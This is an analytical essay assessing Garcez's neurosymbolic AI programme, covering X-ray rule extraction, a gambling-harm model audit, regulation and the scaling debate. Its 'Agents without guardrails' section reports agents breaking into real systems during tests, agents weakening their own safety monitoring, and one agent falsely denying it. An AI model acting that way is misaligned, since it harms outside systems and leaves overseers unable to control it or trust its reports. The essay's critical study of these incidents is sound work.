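The fullest trial of the neurosymbolic cycle concerns pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) trained a standard image network on 400 chest X-rays, half of them healthy, and kept 80 more for validation. The network's last filter layer has 512 image filters, known as kernels. An extraction method called ERIC treats a kernel as "true" for an image when its activity is above its average, then fits a small decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these true and false values.

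The first tree used five kernels. A second network, trained to locate body parts, helped the team identify the region each kernel responded to. Two of the five responded to the right collarbone, which should have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and one had no clear meaning. A doctor removed these three and added kernels for the left and right hilar regions, where vessels and airways enter the lungs. The team then trained a smaller "student" network to reproduce the edited tree.

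The 2023 abstract gives the original network's accuracy as 96.2 per cent, which is its score on its training images. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2024) also gives the validation scores. The trees' fidelity is measured against the original network, and the student's against its teacher.

| Model | Training accuracy | Fidelity | Validation accuracy | Correct out of 80 |
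|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% | – | 92.5% | 74 |
| Extracted tree | 94.5% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 74 |
| Tree after the doctor's edits | 94.8% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 75 |
| Student network | 94.0% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 74 |

The doctor's intervention therefore improved the result by one image. More importantly, the doctor removed features that made no medical sense, and the model worked as well as before. The student had 14.7 million parameters instead of 33.6 million, a reduction of 56 per cent. The 2023 paper put the reduction at almost 90 per cent, but the later figure comes with the parameter counts. *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) describes the interface for this work, which lets clinicians ask what would happen if they swapped one kernel for another.

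The 2023 experiments were an easy test of compression, because a student that learned from a single kernel, for the upper middle of the chest, also got 92.5 per cent of the validation images right. A second network trained in 2024 needed no edits, because its tree already used only medically relevant kernels, but extraction still reduced the number of images classified correctly from 73 to 69. It is also not obvious that the kernels the doctor chose should be called relevant. Radiologists look for effusion at the costophrenic angles, the lower corners of the lungs where fluid tends to collect. The 2023 team placed kernels for those corners in its less relevant group, together with the collarbones, and a network restricted to that group scored 54.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. Apparently the network had learned to detect effusion from other changes in the image, and an expert who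 edits the rules can only choose from what the network has learned.

The number of meaningful kernels depended on the team's thresholds. In 2023, the team linked 99 of the 512 kernels to a body part. In 2024, with looser thresholds, it linked 184 of the 512 in a network with the same accuracy.

These studies are weak evidence about frontier LLMs. The X-ray network gives one of two answers, and a doctor can name the body parts that matter, whereas an LLM picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts it should be using. The relation-learning work that Strömfelt and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 uses toy tasks with blocks and digits. None of the comparisons above includes an LLM. The X-ray team ran the cycle only once and, as of 2023, had not tried images from a different source, so its results do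 not test Garcez's prediction that repeated passes will reduce the need for data, or his claim that the rules will extrapolate. In 2024, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez left applying the cycle to LLMs for further research.

### Predicting harm from gambling

The group's most practical case study, *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), examined models that Playtech, a gambling software firm, uses to identify customers at risk of harm. Garcez wrote it with three people who worked at Playtech. The paper describes a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote, though Tran and colleagues later described the model as a neural network. The explanations took the form of curves rather than rules extracted from the model.

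The models learned from players who had excluded themselves from gambling, with self-exclusion serving as a proxy for harm. Playtech had removed gender from the inputs, but other inputs can reveal it indirectly, so the team tested whether the model's inputs could predict gender and found that they could not. The team then compared the shares of at-risk women and men that the model identified. At one operator, with 4,340 players, the difference was within the team's limit of two percentage points. At another, with 18,275 players, the model identified 53.7 per cent of at-risk women and 46.5 per cent of at-risk men.

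Putting gender back into the model narrowed the gap only because the model then identified fewer at-risk women. The team got a better result by training separate models on women, men and players of unspecified gender, running every player through all three, and keeping the highest risk rating. This cut the gap from 7.2 points to 4.0 and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The team correctly reports this as a 44 per cent reduction, but 4.0 points is still twice its own limit. The bias check also showed that the original model missed nearly half of the at-risk women and more than half of the at-risk men, which seems a larger problem than the gap.

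The team explained the model with feature risk curves, a counterfactual method. A data scientist takes real players' records and sets one feature, such as the share of play that happens at night, to each of 100 values in turn, keeping the other features fixed. The curve shows how the predicted risk changes. It is faithful to the model because it comes from querying the model directly, but it ignores interactions between features.

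One curve showed risk falling for people who gamble almost entirely at night. Industry experts found this implausible and suspected that self-exclusion might be a poor label for the most intense gamblers. The team advised operators to watch those players whatever the model predicted. I find this the most persuasive example of explainability in the group's work, because people who were not AI specialists noticed a possible fault that an accuracy score would not have shown. The example needed no formal logic, so it supports Garcez's case for explanation better than his case for neurosymbolic AI.

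### The accountability ecosystem and regulation

Percy and colleagues use the gambling study to illustrate an accountability ecosystem, in which several kinds of scrutiny make one another more effective. They model it on how societies deal with corporate fraud. Managers have internal auditors, investors have external auditors and published accounts, the public has journalists and whistleblowers, and governments have the law. The standard accounts published for investors, for instance, also give journalists something to examine.

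The order in which a company introduces these checks matters to their argument. Facebook opened itself to an outside civil rights audit from 2018 to 2020, and most civil society groups responded negatively. Percy and colleagues think the audit covered too much and came too early, before the company had found and begun to fix its own weaknesses. They would start with narrow internal audits by outside experts who report to management. Companies could then compare results across an industry, and accreditation bodies could certify them, as Fairtrade does for supply chains. Regulators could later require the practices that work best.

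This sequence is sensible for a company that wants to improve, but it lets the management of a company that doesn't want to improve control what outsiders learn until quite late. The Playtech study cannot resolve this concern because it covers only the company's internal layer and does not report whether fewer customers were harmed.

Garcez's views on regulation follow from this scheme. With Tran and Mota, he wrote in 2025 that worldwide regulation is clearly not achievable in the current geopolitical climate, and that regulation without accountability tends to weaken competitiveness and "may not decrease risks". According to the 2021 paper, weak early rules can create a false sense of security, while demanding ones can favour large companies that can afford to comply. Garcez still wants regulation, but alongside audits, accreditation and technology that makes AI systems easier to inspect.

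He also thinks it is too easy to say that a human will remain responsible. Tran and colleagues argue that when AI agents make some of the decisions, assigning blame to a person does not solve the problem unless that person can question the system and intervene. Accreditation would also need an agreed standard. Chiatti and colleagues propose their RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) as a standard for evaluating AI in general.

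For auditing an LLM, risk curves might be easier to adapt than rule extraction, because they only require querying the model and comparing its answers. But prompts can differ in countless ways, so an auditor would not have the fixed list of features to vary that a gambler's record provides.

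## The record of large models and the dispute over scaling

Much of Garcez's evidence about how LLMs reason was already old when he said in December 2025 that scaling had failed. He relied on a 2024 test of school arithmetic and a 2023 study of models trained on generated text.

### The evidence he cites

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on new versions of questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Models may have seen the original questions during training, so the team turned 100 of them into templates in which the names and numbers vary but the steps to the answer stay the same, and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on these versions than on the originals.

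The models were fairly robust to new names and more sensitive to new numbers, and the overall drop in performance was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test. Garcez therefore overstates the result when he concludes that merely changing the names can affect performance "dramatically".

The team also emphasizes how much scores varied between sets of 100 questions. One small model, Gemma2-9B, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The spread still shows that success depended on the particular names and numbers, since a program that carried out the right steps would score the same on every set.

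Adding irrelevant information to the questions lowered accuracy more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant details like this cut one model's accuracy by more than 65 per cent, and the more capable o1-preview also did significantly worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question did not reliably help. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 were unreliable, but most of those tested had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and all are now several generations old.

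In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. A bell curve illustrates why. If someone draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats the process with each new curve, each fit loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, because the numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve they came from. After 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original. If a tenth of every sample is drawn afresh from the original curve, it stays above 90 per cent.

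Garcez applies this to agents that train on their own output, and suggests that they may make themselves worse instead of better. That is a real danger if nothing filters the output. But AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, learns from its own attempts at proofs after the proof assistant Lean has rejected the wrong ones. Lean's checks give the network new information, so the loss in the bell-curve example need not occur.

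### The plateau that did not arrive

Garcez wrote in August 2025 that improvements were plateauing. The research group Epoch AI had just launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

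The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

These figures bear on Garcez's argument that errors accumulate. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a one-hour horizon means a 50 per cent chance of failure per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5 per cent. Errors still accumulate, but far more slowly. Reliability remains a problem, because on the same assumption a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

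The strongest evidence on extrapolation is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies seeing. Either way, nobody had published a proof for the agents to copy. But the result supports Garcez's complaint about resources, since it took about a century of agent time in total.

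His claim of a plateau was therefore wrong. His claim that scaling failed to produce AGI is harder to test, because he uses AGI to mean adapting to novelty from a few examples, and neither benchmark scores nor time horizons measure how many examples a system needed.

Hallucination has been harder to eliminate. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, pointed out that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, the rate was 33 per cent for o3 and 16 per cent for o1. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that models learn to guess because most tests reward a correct guess and do not penalize a wrong one. On a set of hard factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half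 and got 26 per cent wrong, with almost the same number of correct answers. So developers can reduce hallucination a great deal without adding logic, which counts against Garcez's description of such errors as intractable. But an error rate of 26 per cent is still far from his goal of a system that never hallucinates.

### Agents without guardrails

Garcez also warned in December 2025 that LLMs that execute code and learn from the results could endanger computer systems worldwide if they had no guardrails. Several incidents in 2026 showed that agents can do real damage, even without retraining themselves.

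Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

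Garcez was right about the danger, but his explanation fits these cases poorly. He attributes the risk to executing code "without a formal semantics", that is, without a mathematical account of what the system's computations represent. In the Anthropic tests, the models had received a false premise, "everything here is simulated", and sound reasoning from it could have led to the same break-ins.

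A separate program that limits what an agent can do would have been more useful. Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services described this kind of guardrail at a November 2025 seminar, which Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen summarize in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Amazon's tools for building agents use explicit permissions, and the company applies automated reasoning to its customers' access settings. A check like that might have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests. Cook also proposed measuring soundness in "nines", as engineers do for uptime, with "five nines" meaning 99.999 per cent sound. These guardrails are hybrid systems that don't require extracting rules from the LLM.

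### The case for scaling

The classic argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on large-scale search and learning eventually performed better.

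Scaling laws made the argument quantitative. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with enough data and training, a language model's loss $L$ falls with its number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 16 per cent. That is a modest gain, but its predictability gave companies a reason to invest in much larger models.

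OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, extended the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This version includes the computation a model performs while answering, so it also covers reasoning models. It also supports part of Garcez's complaint about cost, because each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

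Marcus objected in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, that predicting words is not the same as comprehension and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. Both points are correct, and a falling loss did not by itself guarantee better reasoning, but reasoning did improve. Marcus had also argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended. LLMs have since weakened that argument, as Garcez's concession about common sense shows.

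Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Nature article from November 2025, reports that the vast majority of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that neural networks alone would not match human intelligence. The survey predates the results of 2026. The article also gives an example of how adding symbols can reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who had just completed a PhD at MIT, said that a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in pictures with 99 per cent accuracy. Her hybrid of neural and symbolic methods needed a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reached 92 per cent.

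Sutton told Nature that his lesson still applied, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to the manual crafting, in which people write down their knowledge of each subject. Chess programs that search through millions of positions also manipulate symbols, and he counts their success as evidence for his side. Lean's core is a small set of logical rules that works for all of mathematics, and more computation lets a system test more proofs against it, so Lean is compatible with both Sutton's lesson and Garcez's programme. A doctor who edits the rules of an X-ray network is much closer to what Sutton warns against.

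### What counts as neurosymbolic

Both sides can claim the same success on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and both describe it accurately. Researchers at Apple asked LLMs to solve the puzzle without writing code, and Marcus reports that the models broke down at eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. Another group found that models did much better when they could write a program and run it. Someone who favours scaling would say that a larger and better-trained network has learned to write the right program. Garcez sees the program as a symbolic description that works for a tower of any height, and holds that the computer executing it does the symbolic reasoning.

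Garcez's own test is whether the system executes code. Chiatti and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with the four RAIL scales.

| Scale | One end | Other end | LLM with tools | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit pattern-matching | Formal logic | Implicit, with explicit steps when it runs code | Formal proofs, but implicit choice of lemmas |
| Assurances | Needs outside validation | Verified by design | Ranges from unit tests to formal verification | Lean guarantees finished proofs |
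| Interfacing | A network's internal numbers | Purely symbolic statements | Readable programs and tool calls | Accepts users' lemmas, but cannot explain its own |
| Learning | None | Continual learning from data and evolving knowledge | Pre-training, sometimes with feedback from running code | Learns from data and reuses new lemmas |

AlphaProof can guarantee that a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) is correct but cannot explain why it proposed that lemma, so it meets Garcez's demand for soundness but only part of his demand for explainability. AnyBURL, another program on the group's list, does better on explanation. It learns readable rules from medical data, such as "if a drug targets a gene associated with a symptom, the drug is likely to treat that symptom".

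The scales are useful for comparing systems, but they include almost all of them. Chiatti and colleagues even call industrial products implicitly neurosymbolic when ordinary code surrounds a neural network. If Garcez's thesis is only that successful AI will contain some symbolic program, it is nearly impossible to refute, because all software contains one. The agents in the 2026 incidents also executed code, so they were neurosymbolic by his definition, and he would have to count their failures as well as the successes.

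Researchers can switch off a model's symbolic tools to test the more specific claim that such tools improve it. Marcus points to Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many disciplines, on which xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher with tools than without. A stronger claim is that tools explain recent progress more than better networks do. The best version of Grok 4 scored about 44 per cent with tools in July 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 on the same exam. Because both models had tools, access to them cannot alone explain the rise, although better tools or greater skill in using them may have contributed.

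In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus makes the stronger claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. In its leaked source code, he found a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he recognized as classical symbolic AI. But the leak shows only that the component exists. To measure its contribution, one would have to run an older model in the same program, or the current model in a much simpler one.

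Garcez's most distinctive claim is that the neurosymbolic cycle will produce more reliable AI that needs less data. The claim is easy to refute in principle, but nobody has tried the cycle on a full-sized LLM, and it played no known part in the 2026 results. Thanapalasingam and colleagues acknowledge that neurosymbolic research still relies on synthetic problems, such as adding handwritten digits, and that practical use at scale remains an open challenge. Garcez has therefore held LLMs to a much higher standard than his own alternative has yet met.

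### Garcez and Gary Marcus

Garcez and Marcus spoke at the AGI Debate, an online event that Marcus co-organized on 23 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Marcus doubted that current methods would deliver reasoning, abstraction, compositionality (building complex meanings from simpler parts) and factual accuracy. According to Marcus's account in *An epic AI Debate* (2022), Garcez called it urgent to bring in symbolic methods and a richer semantic framework. The speakers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Jeff Clune were more optimistic about existing techniques, and Clune thought AGI might arrive by 2030.

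Garcez's concerns were also political. According to Stevenson (2023), writing for Garcez's university, he called for AI that is energy-efficient, verifiable, explainable and accountable. He linked recent attacks on democracy in Brazil, his home country, to disinformation that AI could make worse, and proposed measuring AI against the United Nations' sustainable development goals.

Marcus and Garcez largely agree about what is wrong with neural networks. Like Garcez, Marcus uses the function $f(x) = x$ as an example. A simple network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically returned 1110, because the correct last digit had always been 0 in training. A person would see that every digit follows the same rule. Marcus proposes using operations over variables, which apply to any value, including values the system has not encountered. He also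 calls Garcez's 2009 book with Lamb and Gabbay foundational.

Garcez and Marcus differ more in what they study. Garcez wants to prove which logics a network can compute, and he prefers to control its structure or training. Marcus mostly cares that the machinery for manipulating symbols is there, inside the network or beside it. He says it would be "a defeat for symbol-manipulation" if a neural network succeeded and none of its parts corresponded to symbol manipulation. This is a clearer test than Garcez offers, but applying it requires working out how the successful network operates, which is the same problem Garcez faces with extraction.

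Marcus draws on psychology to argue for innate structure. He and his colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-old infants could recognize a pattern such as "la ta ta" in entirely new syllables. He thinks robust AI will need built-in machinery for variables, and probably some innate constraints on causal knowledge, although it should learn most of its knowledge. Garcez is also willing to build in logic, but he argues from theorems and engineering instead of infant development, and he allows any rule to change in response to data.

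Marcus and Garcez disagree more sharply about world models. Marcus's central claim in 2020 was that AI will not be robust unless it maintains a detailed internal model of the outside world and reasons with it. For example, if someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's, the system should keep track of where the clothes are. He still holds this view, and considers hybrids necessary but not sufficient. Garcez considers representing the real world much harder than describing a network. He would therefore accept a perfect extraction from a network that lacks a good world model as an explanation, but it would leave Marcus's main problem unsolved.

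Marcus and Garcez also disagree about regulation. Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023 alongside Altman, and called for a safety review like the one for new drugs before companies release AI systems widely. Garcez would start with internal audits and leave binding rules until later.
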